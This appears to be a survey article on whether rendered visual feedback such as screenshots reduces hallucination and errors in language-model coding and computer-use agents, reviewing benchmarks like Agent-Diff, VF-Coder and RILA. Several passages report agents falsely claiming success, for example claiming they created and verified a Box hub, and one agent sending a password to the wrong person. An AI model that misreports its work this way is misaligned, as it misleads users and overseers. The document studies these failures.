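# Rendered Visual Feedback and Hallucination in Language-Model Agents

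## Agents, rendered output and hallucination

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools over several steps and receives the result of each action. Agents write programs, build web pages, draw diagrams and operate ordinary software. Much of this work has a visible result, such as a web page, chart or 3D scene produced by code, or a screen that changes after a click. Rendered output is the image of such a result. Visual feedback is rendered output, or a description of it, that the agent receives before its next step. Only a multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text, can read the image itself.

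Agents make mistakes, and they also hallucinate, meaning they assert things that nothing in their instructions or observations supports. An obvious remedy for both problems is to show the agent what its code produced. Researchers have mostly tested this remedy by checking whether the finished work improved, and fewer have counted the agent's false claims.

### A shark, its teeth and its fins

*Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (Reux, Acher and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that illustrates most of the problem. A user asks an agent to remove the teeth from a drawing of a shark written in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams from code. The agent has to find the lines that draw the teeth, but it is hard to tell from the code what the picture shows. GPT-4 interpreted it as an abstract landscape and Gemini 3 as a seagull. The agent deletes the lines that draw the fins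 instead. To extend the paper's example, suppose the edited program compiles without an error and the agent tells the user that the teeth are gone.

The model in this story only produces text. The software around it, the harness, runs its tool calls, returns the results and decides when the work is accepted. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts tools, sandboxes, memory, validators, permission boundaries and feedback channels among the parts of a harness. Here the harness saved the file, ran the compiler and reported that compilation had succeeded. It could also have returned a picture of the shark. Whoever builds the harness decides whether the model receives that picture, and without it the model's ability to read images doesn't help.

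### Kinds of agentic hallucination

The agent made a bad edit and then a false report, and only the report is clearly a hallucination. An agentic hallucination is an action, parameter, state or outcome that the agent asserts or relies on without support in what it was given or observed. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tests agents in replicas of four office services (Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar) and sorts their errors into categories that are usable here. The right-hand column below applies the paper's definitions to the shark.

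| Kind | Definition in Agent-Diff | What it could look like in the shark task |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | Asserting an invented value, such as an ID, a name or a timestamp | Giving line 212 as the place of the teeth in a file of 90 lines |
| Action | Claiming a step that the record of the run does not contain | "I looked at the drawing", when no image was ever opened |
| State | Inventing a fact about how things stand | "The teeth are on a hidden layer", when there is no such layer |
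| Outcome | Claiming success against the evidence | "The teeth are gone" |
| Capability | Crediting a tool with a power it lacks, or inventing an endpoint | Calling a TikZ command that does not exist |
| Context | Citing information absent from the prompt, the run and the tool output | "As you asked, I kept the tail", when the user never mentioned it |

Pysklo and colleagues exclude several related errors from these categories. An agent that guesses a default without checking has made an assumption error, and one that forgets an earlier step has lost track of the state, but neither has made anything up. Deleting the fins is also a mistake of this kind, as is placing a chart legend on top of the bars. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction, treating hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong actions. Clicking a button that does not exist counts as hallucinated,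 but going to the wrong page is only wrong.

The subset relation does not hold for reports. An agent might delete the right lines, never open the picture, and tell the user that it checked the picture, in which case the drawing is correct but the claim is fabricated. Definitions also differ on misreading. If an agent looks at the rendered shark and mistakes the fins for teeth, Zhang and colleagues would call this hallucination because they include misperceived information, whereas Agent-Diff uses the word only for invention. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) has a still broader definition, covering fabricated or misjudged behaviour at any stage of an agent's work. These differences make hallucination rates hard to compare across studies.

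In Agent-Diff, hallucination appeared in 36.8% of 3,955 runs, with invented parameters counted separately under parameter errors. Across nine models, all from 2025, the rate ranged from 12.3% for DeepSeek-v3.2 to 61.7% for Llama 4 Scout. A language model did the labelling, so these figures are estimates. When Pysklo and colleagues gave the agents documentation for the service, hallucination fell by 21.2 percentage points. The drop suggests that agents hallucinate partly because they lack information. Showing them images is also meant to supply missing information, but this experiment used no images.

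### Open and closed loops

An agent works in an open loop when it acts without seeing the result, and in a closed loop when the result feeds into its next decision. *AnimWeb-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rebuild an animated web page from a video, includes a log of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, working both ways on one page. With the video alone, Codex studied sheets of small frames, wrote the page and returned it without viewing it. Full-size frames of the original gave it more detail, but it still did not view its own page. In the last setting alone, it recorded its page, extracted frames, compared them with the original and revised the code. An agent therefore has to see its own output to close the loop, and more input about the target is not a substitute.

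Reux and colleagues put the closed loop into symbols:

c(t+1) = G(c(t), f(t)), where f(t) = V(c(t))

Here c(t) is the code after t rounds. G is the generator, the model that produces or edits the work. V is the verifier, the model or program that judges the work and may return criticism. Its feedback, f(t), is in this case a score and a comment. The generator and verifier can be the same model. In the version that Reux and colleagues ran, the generator makes a first edit from the user's instruction, a renderer turns the code into an image, and the verifier compares the image with the instruction. The loop stops at a perfect score or after five rounds.

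The short formula leaves out the renderer. If R(c) is the image that code c produces, a text-only verifier judges c(t), while a visual one judges R(c(t)), with or without the code. In the shark task, a verifier with the image can notice that the teeth are still there and the fins are missing, and the next call to G can put the fins back. A verifier with only the code may pass this faulty edit, which is a false acceptance. It may also fail a correct edit, which is a false rejection, and cause the generator to change a drawing that was already right.

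Agents commonly get text feedback on their work, which makes the effect of visual feedback harder to measure. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software repair and development, compares agents that can use an application's visual interface with agents restricted to code. The restricted agents still run builds, tests and their own scripts, and read the output. Any gain over them therefore shows what the interface adds to the considerable feedback they already get. If the restricted agents never ran anything, the gain could come from error messages instead of the interface.

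Feedback of either sort serves grounding, which means tying a decision or claim to evidence from the environment. (In work on agents that operate screens, the same word often means finding where a button is. That is a separate skill, element location.)

### Evidence from before agents could see

The idea that observations curb hallucination began with text. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) prompted PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, to alternate between written thoughts, actions and observations. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on two or more Wikipedia passages, the actions were searches and look-ups, and the observations were the sentences they returned. The comparison was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. It used the same worked examples without the actions and observations, so the model could rely only on its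 memory.

The researchers then labelled 200 runs by hand, 50 right and 50 wrong from each method. Hallucinated facts or reasoning explained 56% of the failures without observations and none of the failures with them. Among right answers, 14% involved hallucination without observations and 6% with them. Weighting these shares by each method's accuracy suggests that hallucination was involved in roughly 44% of all answers without observations and 2% with them.

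However, accuracy hardly changed. ReAct answered 27.4% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and chain-of-thought answered 29.4%. Other errors had replaced the hallucinations. Reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% of chain-of-thought's, and the model often repeated the same thought and action. In another 23% of ReAct's failures, the search had returned nothing useful. Observations did help on Fever, a fact-checking set where small details decide the answer. ReAct scored 60.9% there, and chain-of-thought scored 56.3%. Grounding can thus remove most fabrication without raising the success rate, and success rates alone would not show this effect.

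ReAct also reported large gains on planning tasks. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traces these gains to the close resemblance between the prompt's worked examples and the task, rather than to interleaving thoughts with actions. This criticism does not apply to ReAct's hand count of hallucinations, but it is a good reason to ask which part of a loop caused the improvement whenever a loop improves results.

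Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested models that received no observations at all. The models answered a question, reviewed their answer and answered again without new information, a process the paper calls intrinsic self-correction. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. The models could not reliably tell their right answers from their wrong ones, and on the same problems GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. That figure makes the method look better than it is, since the score can never fall if right answers are never changed. Still, accuracy rose instead of falling when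 the only outside information in each round was whether the answer was right.

Newer models have weakened the general claim. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with five more recent models and found gains on every benchmark when it pooled the models. The largest gain was on SAT, a puzzle in which the solver must find true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. There, a second pass removed about 66% of the errors on average. A candidate SAT solution is easy to check line by line, and models changed right answers to wrong ones in at most 2.1% of cases. On two harder sets of reasoning and knowledge questions, that figure reached 13.25%. Training can also help. *AhaPro* (2026) cites SCoRe, which teaches self-correction through reinforcement learning over several turns.

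So the 2023 result is now best read as being about whether a model can check its work. Models can often repair what they can check. Stav and colleagues did not test code writing, but the shark example suggests that code can be hard to check without seeing its output, since it is much easier to tell whether the teeth are gone from a picture than from TikZ code.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides repair into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. An image may help with some of these steps more than others. In an experiment in *Coding with Eyes* (2026) on programs with graphical interfaces, adding visual information to the debugging stage raised the share of tasks solved from 24.79% to 27.64%. Giving the model that writes the fix a screenshot of the bug added only another 0.65 points. Both gains are small, but most of the benefit came from detecting that there was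 an error.

### What the image adds, and whether the model uses it

The case for visual feedback depends on the image giving the model information it lacked and on the model using that information.

For a self-contained drawing, the code and the renderer fully determine the image, so a model that could predict the renderer's output exactly would learn nothing from seeing it. GPT-4 was far from able to do this with the shark, though newer models may be closer. In *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?*, Zhou, Ban and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra draw 200 prompts by writing code for a browser canvas. The drawings met 83.0% of the checks when the agent received only execution results, and 85.6% when it also saw the canvas after each turn. Either the model could predict most of the picture from its own code, or it saw faults in the picture and failed to act on them, and we can't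 determine which from the two averages.

Some tasks in CUA-SWE depend on requirements or operating details that appear only in the running application's interface, so an agent can't find them by reading the source code.

Text-based agents show how the second condition fails. In one Agent-Diff run, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create a "hub" in Box and put eight files in it. Hubs are newer than the training data of most models in the benchmark. Without documentation, the model tried a different feature, received an empty response, looked again and found only a collection named Favorites. It then reported that it had created the hub, added the files and verified the result. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that had to message two coworkers in turn. The click that should have opened the second conversation failed and the page still displayed the first, but the agent continued as if it had switched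 and sent the second person's password to the first. In both cases the model had received evidence that contradicted its belief and didn't use it, and a model can fail to use a screenshot in the same way.

### Three things that studies measure

Visual fidelity is how closely the rendered output matches the request or a reference image. Zhou and colleagues measure it by having a vision model answer a checklist about each drawing (is the object there, is the count right, is the text legible), and the score is the share of yes answers. Fidelity is a matter of degree, which can mislead, because a drawing of a shark with all its teeth but no fins still closely resembles the requested picture.

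Task success measures whether the agent did the job. Agent-Diff compares the service's database before and after the run, and fails any run that made an unrequested change. The finless shark scores zero on task success regardless of how the agent describes it.

The rate of fabricated claims concerns what the agent says. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, separates false success, where an agent claims completion but the state of the system contradicts it, from honest failure, where the agent admits that it could not finish. Both score zero on task success. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports the same problem in tool-use benchmarks. When a tool fails, an invented result and a truthful report of the failure get the same score if both leave the final answer wrong. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier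 LLM Agents*, compare the agent's final message with the record of its tool calls. They call a contradiction between the two an overclaim, whether or not the work itself is correct, and distinguish it from hallucination in the older sense, which concerns the input or facts about the world. Their standard example, claiming to have read a file that the agent never opened, would be an action hallucination in Agent-Diff's terms.

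An improvement on one measure is weak evidence of improvement on another. Suppose giving an agent an image raises its task success from 60 runs in 100 to 70, and the agent falsely reports success in half of its failures both before and after. False reports fall from 20 to 15, but the agent is just as likely to misreport a failure.

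## What an image shows that logs, page structure and files do not

An image of a running program leaves out most of the program. Let s be the program's state, meaning everything that determines its future behaviour, including its code, the values in memory and the files it has written. Rendering turns s into an image, R(s), and different states can produce the same image. In a spreadsheet, a long entry that spills over an empty neighbouring cell can look like two filled cells. In a window that fits only 40 rows, a 400-row table missing its last 300 rows looks the same as the complete table, except for the scroll bar.

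If a correct state and a faulty one produce the same image, a verifier that receives only the image cannot tell them apart, however well it reads images. Whatever rule it follows will sometimes accept the faulty state or reject the correct one. Any other single source, such as a log, a saved file or the page structure (the tree of elements that a browser builds from a page's code), has the same weakness, but each leaves out something different. Two sources together can distinguish any pair of states that either one can distinguish alone. This is the basic argument for adding images to the text that agents already get, and equally for keeping the text.

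Some checks mark results as different when they should count as the same. *RecreationWorld* (2026) includes a log of an agent rebuilding an image-processing program on Windows. The agent had to compare four image files with those from the original program. It first compared hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file's bytes, and all four differed. When it decoded the files into pixels, two matched exactly, so a check on hashes alone would have wrongly rejected them. The other two, which were histogram plots, differed in about 3% of their pixels, and the agent then looked at the plots. Finally, it counted the elements in the program's window to confirm that a Clear View button had restored the starting state, which comparing files could not have shown.

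Much of the state that matters in desktop applications does not appear on the screen. Sun, Yu and colleagues note in *VeriCUA* (2026) that a run can look successful while its visible edits remain unsaved. For *OpenComputer* (2026), Wei, Ma and colleagues wrote programs that check 33 desktop applications by querying each one directly, for example through a browser's debugging interface or the database that holds its settings. These programs agreed with human reviewers more closely than a language-model judge did, especially where success depended on fine details of the application's state.

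### A Save button that does nothing

Suppose an agent writes a web page for taking notes. Its Save button should write the note to a file and display the word "Saved". The button has the right label and position, but clicking it does nothing. The table compares this fault with four others the same button could have and lists the evidence that would expose each one. The last two columns assume a click with a real mouse pointer.

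| Fault | Log | Page structure | Screenshot | Screenshot after a click | Saved file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The button has no click action | No | Rarely | No | Yes, nothing changes | Yes, no note |
| The click action crashes | Yes, after the click | No | No | Yes, nothing changes | Yes, no note |
| A banner covers the button | No | Only by working out positions | Yes | Yes | Yes, no note |
| The button displays "Saved" but writes nothing | No | No | No | No | Yes, no note |
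| The button has no name that a screen reader can use | No | Yes | No | No | No |

When a button has no click action, the log stays empty because nothing has failed. The page structure lists the button and its label, but normally not the actions that scripts attach to it. A working button and a dead one also look identical in a screenshot, but screenshots taken after a click differ. Control engineers call a system observable when its outputs over time are enough to work out its internal state, and clicking makes more of a program observable in this sense.

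A working button would also leave the picture unchanged if the page were designed to save without displaying a message, and a verifier that checked for a change would wrongly reject it. A test script can also trigger the button directly, without a pointer for the banner to block. The note then appears on disk and the test passes, although no user could reach the button.

The false "Saved" message is the worst case for an agent that relies on screenshots, because the screenshot supports the wrong conclusion. If the agent then tells the user the note is safe, it has made a mistake, but it has not hallucinated in the sense used here, because it did observe the message. More screenshots of the same page would make the agent more confident without correcting the mistake.

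### Desktop programs built with and without sight

*Coding with Eyes* tests these differences most directly. Its benchmark, InteractGUI Bench, has 984 tasks, each based on a real Linux desktop application. The agent receives screenshots of the application and a written instruction, and has to write a working imitation in PySide6, a Python toolkit for desktop interfaces. An evaluation script then runs the imitation through about nine steps on average. Some steps click, type or choose from a menu, while others check that an element exists, that its colour is close enough or that the layout resembles the original. A task counts as solved only if every step passes. The script finds elements through the accessibility tree, the structure that screen readers use, so a program that looks perfect can fail because a button has no readable name.

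The researchers also built VF-Coder, a system of three agents. A planner sets the tasks. A GUI Operator launches the program, reads its screenshots and terminal log, clicks through it and reports faults. A Code Fixer then edits the source code. The main experiment used only Google's Gemini-3-Flash model, running it alone, inside VF-Coder, or inside Gemini CLI or Cursor CLI, two coding agents that rely on text feedback.

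| System | Tasks solved | Programs that failed to start | Click steps passed | Colour checks passed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash alone | 21.68% | 25.20% | 58.62% | 58.35% | $0.01 |
| With Gemini CLI | 24.81% | 7.14% | 61.66% | 66.91% | $0.13 |
| With Cursor CLI | 25.46% | 1.59% | 73.64% | 66.95% | $0.17 |
| With VF-Coder | 28.29% | 4.47% | 71.33% | 75.93% | $0.21 |

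Text feedback was enough to fix most programs that would not start. Cursor CLI cut these failures from one program in four to fewer than one in sixty, and its programs also passed slightly more click steps than VF-Coder's. VF-Coder's lead came from colours and from elements that should have been on the page (58.41% of those checks passed, against 53.45% for Cursor CLI). This fits the observability argument, since a wrong colour doesn't leave a message in the log as a crash does.

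VF-Coder's overall lead over Cursor CLI is a modest 2.83 points, or about 28 tasks. Cursor CLI also achieved over half of VF-Coder's gain over the bare model. Under every system, most programs still failed at least one check, including programs that started without trouble.

These systems differ in more than visual input, so the VF-Coder ablation mentioned earlier is more informative. Adding the GUI Operator to a text-only version gained 2.85 points. Giving the Code Fixer a screenshot as well as the operator's written description gained another 0.65 points, or about six tasks.

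This is probably because detecting a fault and repairing it need different information. Someone has to see that two labels overlap, but a written description can then give the Code Fixer most of what it needs, because it makes the repair in the code. Appearance seems harder to put into words. A trained model scored how closely each program's layout resembled the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. The GUI Operator had raised the average from 0.519 to 0.539, and the Code Fixer's screenshot raised it to 0.558. The screenshot therefore helped with repair, mostly by making the result look closer to the original without turning a failed task into a solved one.

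The text-only version could only read source code and run shell commands, so it could neither see nor click. Clicking can reveal faults that looking alone would miss, as the Save button shows, so the 2.85-point difference reflects the loss of both abilities. The differences are also small for a benchmark of this size. If the two runs were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points. It is smaller than that because both runs used the same tasks, but a gain of 0.65 points is still consistent with no effect on the number of tasks solved.

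The GUI Operator's instructions contain a version of the silent-save problem. Under them, if the operator performs the same action twice and the screen does not change, this is definitely a bug. An operator following that rule would correctly report the dead Save button, but it would also report a working button that saves without showing a message.

Two web benchmarks show where text keeps its advantage. On 80 difficult pages from Design2Code, which tests rebuilding web pages from screenshots, VF-Coder scored highest for position and colour, but its text score of 96.31% was below the 98.65% of a method that added the original page's extracted text to the prompt. On WebGen-Bench, which tests websites written from instructions, VF-Coder repaired sites that another agent had built and raised their accuracy from 31.8% to 41.8%, but the share of sites that failed to start stayed at 14.7%. There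 was no text-only repair round for comparison, so some of that ten-point gain may come from the extra work rather than the images.

### When screenshots were the worst feedback

*Computer-Use Agents as Judges for Generative User Interface* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to be the opposite. One model wrote 52 small web applications, and a second agent tried to complete 30 tasks in each by operating the screen. A vision model then commented on what had happened, and the first model revised the application in response. The researchers gave the vision model either the list of actions, the screenshots, or a "dashboard", a single image combining the task, its outcome, the actions and cropped views of the parts of the screen the agent had used.

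Across two pairs of models, screenshots alone mostly gave the worst results and the dashboard gave the best. When GPT-5 wrote both the code and the comments, the applications supported 62.1% of the tasks after feedback based on actions alone and 70.8% after feedback from the dashboard. The screen-operating agent completed 18.7% of the tasks with actions alone and 25.7% with the dashboard.

GPT-5's original applications supported 67.9% of the tasks and let the agent complete 24.5%. Revising them from the action list alone made them worse, while revising with the dashboard raised those figures by 2.9 and 1.2 points. Much of the dashboard's advantage over the action list therefore came from not making the applications worse. Combining the dashboard with a text source helped more. GPT-5 read each page's code and listed the tasks that the page could not support. When it revised using both this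 list and the dashboard, support rose to 81.5%. Using only the list of unsupported tasks lowered support to 60.5%.

Bare screenshots may be weak because many of the faults lie in what happens between two states. An unchanged page looks the same after a click on a dead button, after a click that missed, and before any click. The list of actions helps to distinguish these cases. VF-Coder's GUI Operator already had that information because it chose the clicks itself, and it could also read the terminal log. The two studies are therefore compatible, and both support combining screenshots with a record of the agent's actions.

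The two studies also measured different things. Lin and colleagues wanted applications that an agent could use, and the revisions sometimes removed decoration or added plain buttons beside a slider, whereas InteractGUI Bench measures resemblance to an original. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the model that revised the code, GPT-5, worked from written comments and never received an image. The comparison therefore shows which evidence leads to useful comments, but not how well GPT-5 would have revised the code from the images themselves.

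### When the picture and the file disagree

*StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared visual and structured evidence on the same tasks. Its system for desktop work includes a verifier that decides whether each step is complete. The verifier looks at the screen and can also request a read-only check, such as searching a file, reading the browser's current address, inspecting spreadsheet cells or running a harmless shell command. The paper compared it with a screenshot-only verifier on 354 runs by the open model Qwen3.5-27B. The tasks came from OSWorld-Verified, a desktop benchmark whose own checking programs supplied the right answers.

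The screenshot verifier recognised 67% of the runs that had succeeded, and the structured verifier recognised 81%. Precision, the share of accepted runs that were correct, was about the same for both, so the file checks helped mainly by preventing false rejections rather than by exposing false successes. The paper's F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of successes recognised, imply a precision between 70% and 75%, so at least a quarter of the runs that either verifier accepted had failed.

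The researchers then reviewed 100 intermediate steps on which the verifiers disagreed. They judged the structured verifier right in 63, the screenshot verifier right in 31 and 6 unclear. In one task, the agent had to extract an image from a document and set it as the desktop wallpaper. The export appeared on screen to have worked, but no matching file existed, so the structured verifier did not mark the step complete until the image was on disk. In other cases, the screenshot verifier rejected finished work because the proof was in a terminal's output or in the application's internal state.

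The screenshot was right when the structured check was out of date or tested only a stand-in for success. For example, a search for a file by name might find one left over from an earlier attempt. Some checks also missed a confirmation that had just appeared on the screen. In StructAgent, a clear yes or no from a structured check overrides the verifier's judgement of the screenshot, so a stale match can override accurate visual evidence. Wu and colleagues suggest relying first on structured checks known to be dependable and using visual evidence as a fallback and cross-check.

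*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a verifier that first examines the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's operations, then earlier screenshots, and only then runs commands to inspect hidden state. It can stop as soon as the evidence is clear, which saves effort. But a convincing final screenshot, such as one with a false "Saved" message, could end the inspection before the verifier checks the file.

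Whether visual or structured evidence deserves more trust depends on the task. Wu and colleagues found structured evidence most useful for programming and operating-system tasks, which leave behind files, command output and web addresses. For documents and slides, success often depends on layout, so the verifier had to rely on visual evidence.

### A webcam and a mirror

Software generates screenshots, so a screenshot can be correct while the physical screen is wrong. In September 2026 the developer Justin Schroeder posted a photograph of a MacBook in front of a mirror. He wrote that the computer was using its webcam to look at its own screen to improve support for an AMD Radeon graphics chip in Omarchy, a version of Linux. Tom's Hardware's *Old MacBook uses a mirror, webcam, and AI agent* took this to mean that a coding agent was adjusting the graphics driver and watching the effect.

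The blog post *MacBook looking at itself in a mirror to self-improve* quotes the chatbot Grok's explanation of why an ordinary screenshot would not be enough. The source calls for some caution, but the mechanism is plausible. A screenshot copies the image from the computer's memory. The graphics hardware still has to send that image to the panel with the right timing and colour correction, and a driver fault at this stage can turn the screen black or shift its colours while the copy in memory stays intact. If D stands for this last stage, a screenshot captures R(s) and a person sees D(R(s)). A fault in D may leave no trace in any file or screenshot, and then only a picture taken from outside, such as the webcam's in this case, can show it. Fu and colleagues similarly class raw perception and physical state as things that code can handle only after something has sensed them.

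The evidence for this case is one developer's post and photograph, with no measurement of whether the driver improved. Tom's Hardware assumed that the agent was something like Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *AI on Intel MacBook laptop uses webcam and mirror* (Udinmwen, 2026) went beyond Schroeder's post, with a headline that described the computer as rewriting its own driver without a programmer in the loop. A webcam also adds its own distortions, so if the agent saw a blue tint in the mirror, it would still have to work out whether the driver or the camera had caused it.

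## Measured gains from rendering, inspecting and revising

Most tests of visual feedback use a loop of rendering, inspecting and revising. Scores usually go up, but it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the image, because the loop also gives the generator more attempts, more advice and sometimes a choice between versions.

### One cycle for a web page

Sansford, Law and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation*, and Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rendering-in-the-Loop*, built loops of this kind for web pages. If such a loop were working on the note-taking page with the Save button, each cycle would have eight steps, and any of them could go wrong.

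1. Run the code. The harness opens the page in a browser, usually one without a visible window. A script error may leave the page blank, and Sansford and colleagues tell their critic to treat a blank screenshot as a rendering failure. Their pages also fetch a styling library from the internet, so a lost connection would produce an ugly page from correct code.
2. Wait for the page to load. Fonts, images and data can arrive after the page first appears. If the harness captures the page too early, the list of notes may still be empty, and the generator may try to repair a list that works.
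3. Choose a window size. The Save button may sit beside the text box on a wide screen and overlap it on a phone. One screenshot tests one size. (3D work adds the choice of a camera angle.)
4. Capture the image. The harness can capture the visible part of the page or its full length, but neither includes menus and messages that appear only after a click. Sansford and colleagues avoid the problem by telling the generator to keep everything visible at once and not to use pop-ups. This makes the page easier to inspect, but it also changes what the user gets.
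5. Pass the image to the model. Many systems shrink large images first, and small text on a long page can become unreadable.
6. List the defects. The model may miss a fault or report one that does not exist. It also needs the user's request, since a tidy page without a search box looks fine unless the user asked for one.
7. Edit the code. A comment such as "improve the spacing" does not identify a line to change. A generator that rewrites the whole page can also break parts that worked, which is why Guo and colleagues' system, RILA, makes local edits.
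8. Render again. If the browser displays a stored copy of the old page, the model will complain about a fault that the generator has already fixed.

### Three rounds on real web requests

Sansford and colleagues tested their loop on 600 requests from WebDev Arena, a public site where people ask for a web page and vote between two models' attempts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet looked at each screenshot alongside the user's request and wrote a critique. The model that had written the page then combined this critique with its own reading of the code and rewrote the page without receiving the screenshot.

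A vision-language model scored every version from 1 to 10 on four criteria, and the researchers averaged the four scores. The model used only the screenshot to score appearance and how well the visible page met the request, and only the code to score code quality and how well the code met the request. On 200 pairs of pages where people clearly preferred one, the model's ranking agreed with theirs in 69.5% of cases, disagreed in 22%, and was a tie in the rest.

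| Generator | First draft | After cycle 1 | After cycle 2 | After cycle 3 | Best version of each page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.24 | 5.56 (+6.2%) | 5.64 (+7.8%) | 5.69 (+8.7%) | 6.17 (+17.8%) |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 7.44 | 7.71 (+3.6%) | 7.82 (+5.2%) | 7.86 (+5.7%) | 8.16 (+9.8%) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 7.58 | 7.96 (+4.9%) | 8.02 (+5.8%) | 8.05 (+6.1%) | 8.40 (+10.8%) |

The percentages are increases over the first draft, so most of the gain came in the first cycle. For Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open model, the average score rose by 0.32 points in the first cycle, 0.08 in the second and 0.05 in the third, while tokens per page grew from about 2,600 to 45,800.

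After three cycles, the average page scored 8.7% higher than its first draft. The paper's headline figure of 17.8% comes from keeping whichever of a page's four versions scored highest, with the same judge used to choose the version and give the final score. Choosing this way raises the average even if the scores differ only because the judge is inconsistent. The highest of four random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about one standard deviation above the mean. The four versions averaged 5.53, so random variation between versions of the same page, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, would be enough to produce a "best" score of about 6.15. Some of the rise is surely real, because the judge often agrees with people, but these scores can't show how much.

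Claude 4.5 Sonnet's best version came after at least one revision in 86% of tasks, but this figure also calls for caution. Three of the four versions are revisions, so picking one at random would give a revision 75% of the time. The system also kept the later version when two scores tied, which also favors revisions.

As a control, the researchers asked Distill-Qwen-14B to improve its first draft without a critique. Its score rose by 1.5%, compared with 6.2% after one cycle of the loop, so the critique helped. But the control removed the image, the written advice and the stronger model's help together. A better test of the image would have had Claude 4.5 Sonnet criticise the code without seeing the page.

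When Sonnet critiqued its own output, without advice from a stronger model, the score still rose by 4.9% in the first cycle. However, the scores that the judge gave from the code alone improved most. After three cycles, the score for how well Sonnet's code met the request had risen by 10.7%, compared with only 2.2% for how well the visible page met it and 5.6% for appearance. Distill-Qwen-14B showed the opposite pattern. Its score for how well the visible page met the request rose by 16.8%, while its code quality fell by 3.2%.

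### The same loop without the browser's feedback

RILA provides a more useful comparison. It rebuilds an interactive web page from a written instruction, a video of someone using the original, and files such as logos. After each round, a browser repeats the video's clicks and typing on the new page, records which actions worked, and takes a screenshot after each success. If an action fails, the browser skips the rest, because a user could not have continued either. A critic then compares the results with the original and suggests fixes, and the generator edits the code with up to 50 tool calls per round.

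RILA can also go back to the best version so far, which it picks with this score:

ERS = (S_int + S_vis) / 2

S_int is the share of actions that worked. S_vis averages three measures of resemblance to the original, based on pixels, text and the general content of the image.

On IWR-Bench, a set of 113 such tasks, three rounds improved every model that Guo and colleagues tried. With Kimi-K2.6 as the critic, GPT-5.5 rose from 55.74 to 63.00 and Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, from 40.40 to 50.34. Kimi-K2.6 rose from 55.61 to 65.85 when it acted as its own critic.

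The researchers then removed parts of the system one after another, keeping Qwen3.5-9B as the generator and a limit of three rounds. The table starts with a single attempt and adds the parts back.

| Version | Interaction | Visual | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.28 | 54.70 | 40.40 |
| Three rounds, rewriting the whole page from a critique | 42.47 | 52.63 | 45.52 |
| Three rounds with local edits | 44.03 | 54.34 | 47.12 |
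| Local edits and browser feedback | 44.49 | 58.05 | 48.56 |
| Local edits, browser feedback and a return to the best version | 46.90 | 58.38 | 50.34 |

Removing the browser feedback cut the visual score from 58.05 to 54.34. The interaction score fell by 0.46, which is too little to interpret on 113 tasks.

Besides removing the screenshots, that step took away the critic's record of which actions had worked and the system's ERS score. Losing ERS should not have mattered, since RILA uses it only to choose a version to return to, and the researchers had already turned that function off. The action record could have mattered, but it mostly concerns interaction, which barely changed, so the screenshots are the most likely cause of the visual decline. The version without browser feedback still had some feedback, because its editing tools could run and check code.

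These figures also show why an improvement over a single attempt says little about images. Let A be the score of a single attempt, B the score of a loop that revises without rendered feedback, and C the score of the same loop with it. Then

C − A = (B − A) + (C − B)

and only C − B measures the contribution of the feedback. For RILA's final score, C − A is 8.16 points, made up of 6.72 points for B − A and 1.44 for C − B. More than four-fifths of the gain came from extra rounds, the critic's advice and careful editing, all of which were available without the browser feedback.

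On the visual score alone, however, the loop without browser feedback scored slightly below a single attempt, so the whole visual gain depended on the feedback. This is hard to see in the final score because interaction makes up about 70% of it. Similarly, VF-Coder's lead over text-based tools came mainly from appearance and missing elements.

Going back to the best version raised the interaction score by another 2.41 points, but few agents could use this method. ERS counts how many actions from the reference video succeed, which is nearly what the benchmark scores, and an agent working from a written request would have no video to replay.

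*Agentic Visual Generation* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that produce images, video, slides and interfaces, recommends keeping the generator, tools, budget and evaluator the same when testing each added ability. Few of the studies below do this.

### Slides and text layouts

In *AutoPresent*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write short Python programs that produce slides. They then gave it the instruction, its program and a snapshot of the slide, and asked for a better program. After three rounds, the overall score rose from 58.0 to 60.1 for detailed instructions with images, from 56.3 to 59.4 for detailed instructions alone, and from 58.5 to 61.4 for brief instructions. The first round usually helped most, and some later rounds lowered the score.

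The study did not test GPT-4o revising its slides without the snapshot, so the image's contribution is unknown. Fewer crashes could also explain nearly all of the 2.1-point gain, because the score measures resemblance to a human-made slide and counts a program that crashes as zero. In the setting with images, 86.7% of the first programs ran, and their slides averaged about 67 points. At that average, three more working programs in every hundred would add about 2 points, even if no slide looked any better.

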